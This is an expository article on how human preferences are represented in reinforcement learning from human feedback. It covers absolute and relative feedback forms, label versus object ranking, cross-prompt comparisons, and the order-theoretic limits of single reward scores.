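# Forms of preference in learning from human feedback: object and label, absolute and relative

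## What counts as a preference in learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. Its best-known use is in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person can often tell which of two answers is more helpful without being able to define helpfulness, and RLHF turns many such judgements into a training signal.

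The standard recipe has three stages, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. Developers begin with a model that can only continue text, and train it on examples of requests with good replies until it answers requests itself. Next they give it a prompt (the input) and collect several responses (its outputs for that input). A rater, usually a paid worker, judges the responses. On a large collection of these judgements the developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the last stage the language model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, give the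 core of what this last stage maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is the language model π's response, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives that response. The second term penalizes π for moving away from π^SFT, the model after the first stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. The rater's feedback enters the formula only through r, so it reaches the language model as one number per response, whether the rater pressed thumbs up or down, chose a grade or ranked five responses.

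*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives two reasons for training a reward model. First, an algorithm could use ratings directly as rewards, but a reward model also covers responses that no rater has seen. Second, comparisons cannot be used directly, because a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a reward for each response, and a comparison only identifies the better of two. Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on pairs of responses, but they still need somebody's preferences between those responses.

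RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert says also includes training on examples and on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Other language models also supply many of the judgements that once came from people, although according to Lambert the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. A model acting as a rater must give its judgements in some form, so developers still have to choose that form.

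### The tree of preference forms

The classification of these forms predates chatbots and comes from preference learning, a branch of machine learning that builds models to predict what people prefer. The field grew up around applications such as recommender systems and search engines. In a conference tutorial titled *Preference Learning*, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz (2010) drew the forms as a tree with two main branches. Absolute preferences are judgments of one item on its own, while relative preferences place items in relation to one another. In a later version of the tutorial, also titled *Preference Learning*, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz (2012) added the word "assessing" to the absolute branch and "comparing" to the relative branch.

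Absolute preferences are either binary, with two classes, or gradual, with more than two. Gradual preferences are either ordinal (grades in a known order) or numeric (scores). Relative preferences are either total orders, which rank every pair of items, or partial orders, which may leave some pairs unranked.

The tutorials illustrate the tree with four items, A, B, C and D. Suppose these are four responses to one prompt, in which somebody who has just finished a first short story asks for an opinion of it. Response A explains accurately, and rather bluntly, why the ending fails. Response B is kinder: it praises the dialogue and only hints at the trouble with the ending. C mocks the writer. D offers two sentences of general advice that would suit any story. One rater's view of the four could take any of these forms, where ≻ means "is preferred to":

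| Form | The rater's judgement |
|---|---|
| Absolute, binary | A 1, B 1, C 0, D 0 |
| Absolute, ordinal | A +, B +, C −, D 0 |
| Absolute, numeric | A 0.9, B 0.8, C 0.1, D 0.3 |
| Relative, total order | A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C |
| Relative, partial order | A ≻ D, B ≻ D, D ≻ C; A and B unordered |

The marks and scores in the first three rows come from the tutorials. The story was made up to go with them, and the two orders fit both.

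C and D have the same label in the binary row, though one is an insult and the other is merely useless. The ordinal row separates them, since 0 ranks above −, but it does not show whether the step from − to 0 is as large as the step from 0 to +. The numeric row is meant to measure these steps. If a rater's scores are taken literally, A beats B by 0.1 and D by 0.6, so the second gap is six times the first. Raters may not be able to judge responses that precisely.

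The total order doesn't record how far apart the responses are or how good any of them is in absolute terms. A rater who thought all four responses were terrible could produce the same order, A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C, as one who admired the first two. Lambert makes the same point about training data. The response that a dataset marks as "chosen" is only better than the alternatives shown, and every response to a prompt may be wrong.

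The partial order omits the total order's claim that A is better than B. A is more accurate and B is kinder, and a rater may decline to weigh accuracy against kindness. A rater who calls them incomparable makes no judgement of better, worse or equal, so this differs from a tie, where the rater judges them equally good. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz also note that an unordered pair in a model's prediction can mean either that a full ranking exists and the model abstains where its prediction is uncertain, or that the preference itself leaves the pair unordered.

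A rater can use both branches at once. The tutorials include a mixed form, a ranking with a line across it that separates the items the person likes from those they dislike. For the four responses, this would be A ≻ B, then the line, then D ≻ C. The line provides the fixed point that a bare ranking lacks, but the rater has to answer one more question.

### The tree in AI alignment

Ji and colleagues brought the tree of preference types into the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In their survey, they reproduce its branches under the heading "Category of Preference" and credit Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's 2010 work. They also adopt the distinction between preferences over objects and preferences over labels, which concerns the kind of item being judged, not the form of the judgement.

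Other surveys from the same period make nearly the same main distinction under different names. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), which Hüllermeier co-wrote, generalises "absolute or relative" to arity, the number of instances a single judgement covers (one, two or more). *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates "relations between several outputs" from "properties within each output".

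Both surveys describe drawbacks of absolute and relative feedback. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, a rater judging a single item has no reference point, so consistency across items depends entirely on the rater. A comparison provides a reference point, but it requires items that a person can sensibly compare, and long rankings are tiring to produce. Jiang and colleagues find relations easier to collect but less informative than properties. These findings summarise the field's experience and may well not hold for a particular task.

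The tree classifies judgements that end in a mark, a score or an order, which are also the judgements that most reward models train on. It does not cover other feedback, such as the corrections, emergency stops and comments in ordinary language that Kaufmann and colleagues list, or the written critiques that Jiang and colleagues count among the properties of an output. For example, the writer of the short story might answer response A with "you are right about the ending, but did you have to put it like that?" This conveys a preference and the reason for it, but the tree has no branch for reasons.

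### The question, the stored data and the model's output

Discussions of "preference data" often conflate what the rater is asked, what the learner stores, and what the learned model can output, though these can differ in form. The tutorials make some of these distinctions. Their list of learning tasks has separate columns for the training information, the prediction, and the ground truth (the standard for checking the prediction). In the task they call multilabel ranking, for example, a program trains on 1s and 0s, outputs a full ranking, and is tested against 1s and 0s. Human feedback needs another column before these three for the question put to the rater, because much can change between that question and the start of training.

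Lambert describes a common comparison question in which the rater sees two responses and picks a point on a scale from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". The interface records the choice as an integer from 1 to 5. This integer belongs on the relative branch because it records a relation between two responses, even though it looks like a rating. Some early work used eight points instead, which rules out a tie. Lambert's example is Anthropic's early research for its Claude models, by Bai and colleagues in 2022, in which the developers reduced the eight points to a binary signal before training the reward model. A rater who finds A slightly better than B and far better than C gives two different answers, but after this reduction the learner stores only that A won each comparison.

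Developers can also keep the strength of a preference. Jiang and colleagues report that Meta, when training Llama 2, stored the level of preference with each pair and used it as a margin, so that training pushed the reward model to score two responses further apart when the rater strongly preferred one.

Ratings of single responses can be stored as comparisons, which are then what the learner sees. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which a language model does the rating, starts from scores for single responses. According to Lambert, its users then pair the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. If the four responses went through this procedure with the numeric scores above, A might be paired with B in one draw and C in another, and the stored pair would not record whether the gap was 0.1 or 0.8. Other datasets, Jiang and colleagues note, make pairs from the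 votes on question-and-answer websites. Those voters were not asked to compare two answers.

Rankings are usually stored as pairs too. A total order of k responses contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C yields six. The partial order, which leaves A and B unranked against each other but places both above D and D above C, yields five, including the implied pairs A ≻ C and B ≻ C. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) calls splitting rankings into pairs naive and notes that current methods still rely mostly on pairs.

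How the sixth pair, A and B, is recorded depends on the buttons offered and the rule for storing responses. Kaufmann and colleagues describe several practices. Many studies offer one button for pairs that are hard to call, whether the items are alike, the rater is unsure or the items are incomparable. They store every press of it as "equally preferable", a fifty per cent chance for each side. Others add a separate "incomparable" button and drop those pairs from the data. At least one team offered no "equal" option because it judged such cases too rare to matter. If a rater refuses to weigh accuracy against kindness, the dataset may therefore record A and B as equally good, omit the pair or, where the interface forces a choice, record a preference for one of them.

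A reward model's output can contain more structure than the data behind it, and the extra structure is a guess. The usual reward model returns one number per response, so it ranks or ties every pair of responses, including pairs on which the data contain no judgement. Similarly, a model trained on the binary labels 1, 1, 0, 0 may score D well above C, although the rater never separated the two. That difference may be correct, but it comes from patterns in other judgements or from chance. Kaufmann and colleagues also caution that developers fit a reward model to comparisons but use it to train a policy (here, the language model), and a model that fits the comparisons well may still lead to a poor policy.

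Developers do not have to rate each response with a single number. Jiang and colleagues describe systems with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and "critic" models that return written judgements. With separate scores for accuracy and kindness, response A could lead on one and response B on the other, which preserves the rater's reason for not ranking them. The conflict returns when developers must decide how to combine the two scores to guide the language model.

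A complaint about a form of preference should therefore say which of the three points it applies to. The complaint that comparisons cannot express how much better one response is holds for the stored pairs in the work of Bai and colleagues, but not for the question their raters answered. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that this mismatch is common: datasets increasingly record graded comparisons, while the usual training method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for two-way choices, and largely ignores the grades. A better questionnaire would not help in such a case. In other cases, the rater had no way to give the missing information, and no training method can recover it. Each form has to be checked at all three points for what it keeps of a judgement and what it loses.

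## Preferences over objects and preferences over labels

Researchers in preference learning also distinguish preferences over labels from preferences over objects. Labels are names on a fixed list, while objects come from an open-ended set and have their own descriptions. In human feedback, this difference determines whether a trained model can evaluate a response that no rater has seen, and whether a judgement about one prompt is relevant to responses to another.

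### Three ranking tasks

Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz set out the distinction in the introductory chapter of a 2010 book on preference learning. They proposed the terms label ranking, object ranking and instance ranking because researchers had no common names for the various ranking problems at the time.

Label ranking starts from an instance x, which is the case at hand, and a finite set of labels, y₁ to y_k. In an election, the instance could be a voter, described by age, occupation and so on, and the labels would be the candidates. The training data are a set of voters with some pairwise preferences for each, written

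$$y_i \succ_x y_j$$

to show that voter x prefers candidate y_i to candidate y_j. From these the program learns a function that takes a new voter and returns a ranking of all k candidates. Every voter faces the same candidates, but the ranking can differ from voter to voter, hence the subscript x. Ordinary classification is a special case. If a program learns to file news articles under k subjects, each correct subject in its training data amounts to k − 1 preferences, one over each of the other subjects.

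Object ranking starts from a set of objects, possibly infinite, with no separate instance. The training data are pairwise preferences z ≻ z′ between some of these objects. The program learns a function that ranks any collection of objects from the set, including new ones. The chapter's example is a search engine. When a user clicks on one result and skips its neighbours, the engine can record that the clicked page was preferred to the skipped ones, and use many such records to rank pages that nobody has clicked on yet.

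Programs usually rank objects by learning a score for each one and sorting by the score. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz trace the idea to "comparison training", which Gerald Tesauro presented at a conference in 1988. His neural network had two symmetric halves that each took in one state, and the training signal showed which of the two states was preferable. Because the halves can be identical, one half can score a single state after training. Reward models trained on comparisons work in much the same way.

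In instance ranking, each training instance comes with one label, or grade, from an ordered set, as when reviewers mark conference papers "reject", "weak reject", "weak accept" or "accept". The program learns to rank new papers so that those in higher grades come first. The instances here are the items to rank, whereas in label ranking they are the circumstances in which somebody ranks the labels. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010) point out in *ECML/PKDD-2010 Tutorial on Preference Learning* that because grades are absolute judgements, the task is in principle to predict them. But success depends on the order, so a program that marks every paper too harshly by the same amount will get many grades wrong and may still rank the papers perfectly. With only two grades, the usual measure is the chance that a randomly drawn item from the higher grade outranks one from the lower. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down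 marks on a chatbot's responses are an example of two-grade data.

### The reversed definitions in the alignment survey

Ji and colleagues swap the two definitions. In their survey, "object preference operates on a set of labels for each instance", while label preference acts on the objects. But the 2010 book they cite defines label ranking as having a set of labels with preferences for each instance.

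A short article by Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz uses the terms "label preferences" and "object preferences" for the same distinction as "label ranking" and "object ranking". Learning label preferences means predicting, for any instance, a preference relation among a finite set of labels, such as a person's preferences among politicians. Learning object preferences means learning to rank any subset of a class of objects, such as web pages.

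The survey first appeared in 2023, and the reversed sentence is still in a revision that cites papers from 2024. It looks like a slip, since nothing else in the survey depends on it. The tree of absolute and relative forms is the same under either reading, and the equations for reward models do not use the two terms. But a reader who relied on the sentence would conclude that learning object preferences ties a program to a fixed list, when the main reason to learn them is to avoid such a list.

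### Responses as objects, prompts as contexts

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the standard form of a record in language-model training: a prompt x, two candidate responses y and y′, and a binary value for which response the rater preferred. (Confusingly, the name for that value is "preference label". It is the rater's verdict, not one of the alternatives.)

At first, this looks like label ranking. The prompt takes the place of the voter and the responses that of the candidates, and the preference holds only for that prompt. Response A from the story example, which bluntly explains why an ending fails, may be the best reply to a writer who wants criticism, but it would make no sense as a reply to someone asking for a train time.

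Label ranking needs a fixed list of labels, but there are too many possible responses to list. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz describe label rankers that learn a separate scoring function for each label. If each possible response were a label, nearly every function would have no training data, and a response that differed from one in the training data only by a comma would count as an unrelated label.

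Object ranking can handle an open-ended set of responses, because a program can score a new text by its features. But an object preference isn't tied to a context, so if the objects are the responses alone, the learner must rank them in the same order for every prompt.

This difficulty arose in web search long before chatbots. A page about jaguars, the animal, suits one query but not another. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz suggest treating the query as a context for the ranking, so that the learner has to carry over what it has learned from one context to another. Human feedback on language models has the same mixed structure, with prompts in place of queries, except that the system writes the alternatives itself.

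A footnote in their chapter also gives a way to combine the two tasks. A label ranker can have k scoring functions, f₁(x) to f_k(x), one for each label, or a single function f(x, y) that takes the instance and the label together. According to the footnote, this is more than a change of notation, because label ranking becomes a kind of object ranking if an instance and a label together count as one object. The reward model r(x, y) has this form, since it scores the prompt and response as a single item.

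Schäfer and Hüllermeier later worked on this idea under the name "dyad ranking". A dyad is a pair of a context and an alternative, each with features. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) follows their 2018 work in replacing each alternative's fixed utility with a function of its features, so the model can score an alternative from its description alone.

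The features of the context and the alternative have to interact, however. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) uses a simple formula for this, in which the context is a person:

$$u(x,z) = x^{\top} W z = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, x_i\, z_j$$

Here x lists the features of the context, z lists those of the alternative, and each entry of the matrix W is the weight on one combination of the two. The formula also works for prompts. Suppose that a prompt has two features, how far it asks for criticism and how far it asks for encouragement, and that a response has two, accuracy and kindness. Let response A have accuracy 0.9 and kindness 0.3, and let response B, the gentler one, have 0.6 and 0.9. The weight is 2 for criticism with accuracy and for encouragement with kindness, and 0.5 for the other two combinations. The scores (invented for illustration) are then:

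| Prompt | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| The writer asks only for criticism | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| The writer asks only for encouragement | 1.05 | 2.10 |

The same weights produce opposite rankings of A and B for the two prompts. If the formula instead added a term for the prompt to a term for the response, the prompt's term would change both scores equally, and the order of A and B could never change. A modern reward model learns its own features from the text and combines them in far more complicated ways, but its score must also depend on how the prompt and response interact.

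This is why a reward model can score a response that no rater has seen. The quality of that score depends on whether the features that mattered in the training data still matter for the new response.

The context in a dyad can be a person instead of a prompt, as in the election example and the formula above. The standard record for language models has a field for the prompt but not for the rater, so a reward model trained on such records learns one set of preferences for all raters. If developers had collected a description of each rater, they could add it to the context without changing the method.

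### Ranking a fixed set of models

Some feedback on AI systems concerns labels in the original sense. A company with five language models may use a router, a program that sends each prompt to one of them, perhaps a cheap model for simple questions and an expensive one for hard ones. To train the router, the developers can collect prompts and record which model gave the better response to each. The prompt is the instance and the five models are the labels. The router learns to rank the five models separately for each new prompt, whereas a leaderboard gives one ranking for all prompts.

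As in RLHF, raters may judge which of two responses is better. The same comparison can be used both to train a reward model and to collect label preferences. Developers can train a reward model on the responses if they keep the texts, but if they keep only the names of the models that wrote them, they have label preferences.

Computer scientists studied this problem before language models became common, under the name of algorithm selection. Different algorithms do well on different problems, and the aim is to choose a good one for each. *Extreme Algorithm Selection With Dyadic Feature Representation* (2020) treats this as label ranking, with problems as contexts and algorithms as labels. It also explains that a method that predicts each algorithm's performance tries to approximate the true value, while a ranking method only has to put the algorithms in the right order. A router that always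 chooses the best model does not need to estimate how good that model's answers are, unless it must also weigh quality against price.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes a common design for label rankers. One function predicts a set of parameters from the instance's features, and another turns these parameters into probabilities for all possible rankings. The Plackett–Luce model, a standard choice, has one positive parameter for each item. It builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next item from those left with probability proportional to its parameter. For two items, it is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

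A router built like this produces five numbers for each prompt. If the company adds a sixth model, the router has no number for it, however many comparisons it was trained on, because it represents each model only by its name. Ranking by pairwise comparison, another method that Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz describe, also can't rank a new model without more training. It trains a separate predictor for every pair of labels and combines their votes. Five models need ten predictors, and a sixth model needs five more, each with its own data.

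A dyadic representation can reduce this burden. If the developers describe each model by its size, price and scores on standard tests, the router can predict how the sixth will do from its resemblance to the other five. The prediction will be poor if the descriptions leave out something that matters, such as one model's unusual skill at legal questions. With plain labels, the router can learn that skill from the comparisons without anyone having to describe it. Labels may therefore be the better choice for a short list that seldom changes, but they can't be used for responses, which are new every time.

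### Comparing responses to different prompts

If a prompt and its response form one object, a rater should be able to compare two such objects even when their prompts differ. Standard preference data contain no such comparisons. Each record has the same prompt on both sides, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts and two responses to each contains 10,000 separate comparisons. A single reward model learns from all of them, and what it learns on one prompt will affect its scores on others. But no record shows whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would not contradict the data.

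Ji and colleagues describe a similar difference in tasks that involve a sequence of decisions, such as controlling a robot. An action preference compares two actions in the same state, while a trajectory preference compares two whole sequences of states and actions. Comparing two responses to one prompt is like comparing two actions in one state, while comparing two different prompts, each with its response, is more like comparing two trajectories that began in different states.

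In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons across prompts and trained a language model on them. They used two datasets, one of Reddit posts paired with summaries and one of open-ended requests for help paired with chatbot replies. Each prompt came with two responses, and in the usual kind of comparison raters chose between them. For the new kind, the researchers picked one response at random for each prompt, matched it with a response to a different prompt, and asked raters which response better answered its own prompt. Raters could also call the two equal. ChatGPT made about 50,000 comparisons of both kinds, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 2,000.

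Human raters agreed somewhat less often when the comparisons were across prompts. On the summaries, they agreed 69 per cent of the time for the usual comparisons and 62 per cent across prompts. On the requests for help, the figures were 70.1 and 68.8 per cent. The paper's text gives the average across prompts as 68 per cent, but the two figures in its table average 65.4. Comparing across prompts therefore seems harder, at least for summaries, though people do not answer at random.

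Comparisons across prompts also recovered information that the usual comparisons lack. Bansal and colleagues looked at pairs of responses that had both won or both lost their original comparisons. Raters preferred one of the two in 71 per cent of these cases and called the rest ties. In one pair of losing responses, the first answered a question about why a dog without fleas was scratching by suggesting dry skin and recommending a bath. The second answered a request for chili recipes by saying that the chatbot had no experience of cooking. The rater preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

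When raters compared a winner from one prompt with a loser from another, they failed to prefer the winner in 48 per cent of cases. They preferred the loser in 19 per cent and called the pair equal in most of the others. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people's view of a response depends on the context of the comparison. That may be true, but raters whose views don't depend on context could also produce these figures. Suppose the two responses to one prompt deserve scores of 0.3 and 0.2, and the two responses to another deserve 0.9 and 0.8. A rater who prefers the loser with 0.8 to the winner with 0.3 is being consistent.

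To train on these judgements, Bansal and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the winning response given its prompt, relative to that of the losing response. Their version, joint preference optimisation (JPO), uses the probability of prompt and response together. Each pair (x, y) contributes β times the following quantity, and training increases the winner's value relative to the loser's:

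$$\log\frac{\pi(x,y)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(x,y)} = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(x)}$$

As before, π is the language model in training and π^SFT is the model it started from. The first term on the right is the one DPO uses, and the second depends only on the prompt. When both sides have the same prompt, the second terms cancel and JPO becomes DPO. When the prompts differ, these terms remain, and Bansal and colleagues regard them as a correction factor. A possible drawback of these terms is that the model can partly meet the objective by making the text of the winning prompt more probable, without improving the response.

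The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with both methods and had ChatGPT compare its output with the datasets' reference responses on 500 unseen prompts. JPO's win rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on requests for help. But JPO had twice as much preference data in these runs, because it used both kinds of comparison while DPO used only the usual kind. In a fairer test, on summaries only, both methods had the same amount of data, and half of JPO's came from each kind of comparison. JPO won 71.9 per cent of the time, 4.2 points more than DPO. Training only on comparisons across prompts gave a win rate of 71.7 per cent.

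So extra data alone does not explain the advantage on summaries. But this advantage is based on ChatGPT's judgments, and ChatGPT also supplied the training preferences. The human comparisons served to measure agreement and to study the two kinds of question, not to train the model.

Comparisons across prompts need only one response per prompt, which helps in languages where text is scarce, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of prompts. The benefit of adding more comparisons may level off, though. On summaries, the win rate rose from 42.4 per cent with 100 comparisons to 71.7 per cent with 9,000, but it changed by less than a percentage point after the first 4,000.

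Some pairs are also poorly suited to comparison. Bansal and colleagues imagine a rater comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with an answer to somebody who wants to steal a neighbour's wifi. The rater would want helpfulness from the first and harmlessness from the second, so their choice may only show which of these they care about more. Bansal and colleagues suggest pairing similar prompts. Ratings can also link prompts, since a rater can grade each answer separately on the same scale. But two answers with the same grade remain unranked, and they note that ratings can contradict people's comparisons.

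## What each form can express, according to order theory and measurement theory

A scale with few grades can force a rater to give two answers the same grade, which leaves them unranked. Order theory, the mathematics of rankings, lets us count the distinctions each form can record, and measurement theory shows what the numbers on a form can mean. If a rater makes no mistakes and would give the same judgements again, any preference missing from the record is one the form could not express.

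### Total, weak and partial orders

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines the usual preference terms using one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. A rater prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. If both hold, A and B are tied (A ∼ B). If neither holds, they are incomparable.

Two properties distinguish the kinds of order. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ D, then A ≽ D. Completeness means that at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds for every pair, so no pair is incomparable. A weak order is transitive and complete, and a total order is a weak order without ties. A partial order is transitive but may be incomplete. For the four responses to the short story, A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C is a total order. A rater who finds the blunt response A and the kind response B equally good has the weak order A ∼ B ≻ D ≻ C. An order that leaves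 A and B incomparable is only partial.

A blank between two responses can have several causes. A rater may not have finished reading one of them, or may be unable to weigh accuracy against kindness, and the blank doesn't show which. *Preference rules for label ranking* (Rebelo de Sá, Azevedo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a voter for whom two candidates with identical proposals are tied, while two candidates she knows nothing about are incomparable. The paper excludes the case of apples and oranges, where the items themselves resist comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes that case and classifies gaps by whether anyone could fill them. More information or reflection may lead to exactly one answer, several answers may be open, or the advantages of the two items may have no common basis for comparison.

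### Counting the orders of four responses

Four responses have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 total orders. The weak orders are easiest to count by the number of tiers, where responses in the same tier are tied:

- With one tier, all four responses are tied, which gives 1 order.
- With two tiers, each response goes in the upper or the lower one. That makes 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, but two of them leave a tier empty, so 14 remain.
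- With three tiers, one pair of responses shares a tier. There are 6 possible pairs and 6 ways to arrange three tiers, which gives 36.
- With four tiers there are no ties, and these are the 24 total orders.

Four responses have 75 possible weak orders. Binary labels can produce at most two tiers, so they express 1 + 14 = 15 of these. A scale with three grades adds the 36 orders with three tiers, for a total of 51. It can't express any of the 24 total orders, because at least two of the four responses must share a grade. Four grades are enough for all 75. In general, a rater can separate all the responses only if there are at least as many grades as responses, which is one reason to ask for a ranking when there are many responses and few grades.

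Counting only the relation ≻, there are 219 partial orders on four items, of which 75 are weak orders. The other 144 come in eight patterns. The number of versions of a pattern is 24, the number of ways to assign the four names to its places, divided by the number of ways to arrange the names without changing any preference. In the second row of the table, for instance, B and C can stay in place or be exchanged, so there are 24/2 = 12 versions.

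| Pattern | Example | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| One preference and nothing else | A ≻ B | 12 |
| One item above two, the fourth unordered | A ≻ B, A ≻ C | 12 |
| Two items above one, the fourth unordered | A ≻ C, B ≻ C | 12 |
| A chain of three, the fourth unordered | A ≻ B ≻ C | 24 |
| Two separate pairs | A ≻ B, C ≻ D | 12 |
| A zigzag | A ≻ C, B ≻ C, B ≻ D | 24 |
| A chain of three, the fourth only below its top | A ≻ B ≻ C, A ≻ D | 24 |
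| A chain of three, the fourth only above its bottom | A ≻ B ≻ C, D ≻ C | 24 |

A tie and an incomparable pair look the same in this count, since neither response beats the other. The partial order from the tutorials, with A and B unordered above D and D above C, is therefore one of the 75, and we can tell that it is incomplete only if the form records ties separately. Recording ties separately raises the number of possible judgements from 219 to 355. (This figure comes from grouping tied responses and then partially ordering the groups. Four responses can form one, two, three or four groups in 1, 7, 6 and 1 ways, and those numbers of groups have 1, 3, 19 and 219 partial orders, so the total is 1 + 21 + 114 + 219 = 355.) Of these, 75 are complete and 280 contain at least one incomparable pair.

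Separate comparisons can also express judgements that are not orders. Four responses make six pairs, so a rater who must pick a winner in each pair has 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers. Only 24 of these are total orders. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ D and D ≻ A. Asking about each pair can reveal these cycles, which asking for a ranking rules out in advance.

### When a single score is enough

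A score assigns each response a number, with a higher number for a better response and equal numbers for a tie. On a finite set of items, such a score exists exactly when the preference is a weak order. One half of this is immediate. Any two numbers are equal or one is larger, and "larger than or equal to" is transitive, so sorting by a score always yields a weak order. For the other half, take any weak order and let each response's score be the number of responses that it matches or beats, itself included:

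$$u(X) = \#\{\,Y : X \succcurlyeq Y\,\}$$

If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X matches or beats everything that Y does, so X's score is at least as high as Y's. If X ≻ Y, X's score is strictly higher, because it includes X itself and Y's score does not. In the weak order A ∼ B ≻ D ≻ C, the scores of A, B, D and C are 4, 4, 2 and 1.

The counting method gives a score for any complete and transitive preference over a finite set, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is mistaken when it states in an aside that some of these preferences have none. The case behind the aside comes from the economist Gérard Debreu and is described in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Preferences*. In it, one good has absolute priority over another, so the second matters only when two bundles contain the same amount of the first. A rater could treat accuracy and kindness this way. If both qualities varied continuously,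 every level of accuracy would need its own interval of the number line for the levels of kindness within it, and the line has no room for that many separate intervals. This problem does not arise for a language model's responses, because there are only finitely many texts below a given length.

Incompleteness does arise for them. Suppose that D, the response with two sentences of general advice, now opens with a warm compliment. B is still kinder and more accurate than D. But D is kinder than A, so a rater who won't weigh kindness against accuracy won't rank A against either B or D. C, the mockery, is worse than all three. A single score would have to give A the same number as both B and D, while giving B a higher number than D. That is impossible, and no single score can represent any of the 144 partial orders in the table.

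In a weak order, whenever one item beats another, any third item must be worse than the first or better than the second (Santhanam, Basu and Honavar, 2014, *Representing and Reasoning with Qualitative Preferences for Compositional Systems*). This property fails here because B beats D, but A is neither worse than B nor better than D.

A weaker kind of score, which is always available, gives B a higher number than D whenever B ≻ D, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. A developer could put A above B, level with B, between B and D, level with D, or between D and C. Each placement is consistent with the rater's preferences but adds information beyond them. A reward model with one output always produces some such placement.

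### Several scores for a partial order

The remedy is to keep more than one score and count a response as better only if it is higher on all of them. The values for A and B in this table are those from the earlier example of prompts and responses, and the rest are equally invented:

| Response | Accuracy | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| A, accurate and blunt | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B, kind and less direct | 0.6 | 0.9 |
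| D, general advice | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D, with the compliment | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C, mockery | 0.1 | 0.0 |

A and B each lead on one score, so the rule leaves them unordered. Both rank above the original D, which ranks above C. Together, these relations form the tutorials' partial order. With the compliment, D is still below B on both scores but is above A on kindness, so A and D also become unordered.

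Every partial order on a finite set has a representation of this kind. If the rater leaves two items unordered, some total orders that agree with all the rater's preferences put one item first, and some put the other first. If each of these total orders is turned into a score, the scores all agree on exactly the pairs that the rater ordered. For four items, two well-chosen scores are always enough, though they need not correspond to qualities that anyone could name.

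Developers who later combine the two scores into one make the comparison that the rater refused to make. With the complimentary D and equal weights on accuracy and kindness, B comes first with 0.75, A second with 0.6 and D third with 0.4. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2, A moves to first. If the weights are swapped, A drops to third, behind D.

### Telling a tie from an incomparable pair

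Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to tell whether a rater who prefers neither A nor B considers them tied or incomparable. Suppose an editor corrects a misspelling in A, and the rater prefers the corrected version, A+, to A. If A and B were tied, A+ would also be better than B, since anything better than A is better than whatever is equal to A. A rater who still prefers neither A+ nor B therefore did not judge A and B equally good.

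The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument for preferences to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published a version he credited to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known example, by Joseph Raz, a person who could succeed either in law or as a clarinettist ranks neither path above the other. Making the legal career slightly more attractive still doesn't put it ahead of the musical one.

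Critics accept the intuition but dispute what follows from it. *The small improvement argument* (2008) develops the objection that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does, where it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. Gustafsson (2013) likewise argues that some of the comparisons in the argument may be indeterminate. On this view, one of the three ordinary relations may hold between A and B, with no fact about which one.

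Ruth Chang accepts that A is neither better nor worse than B, nor equal to it, but denies that they are incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, "on a par". Her argument uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Somebody who thinks that comparability can end at some point along the series, or that the point is vague, will reject that step.

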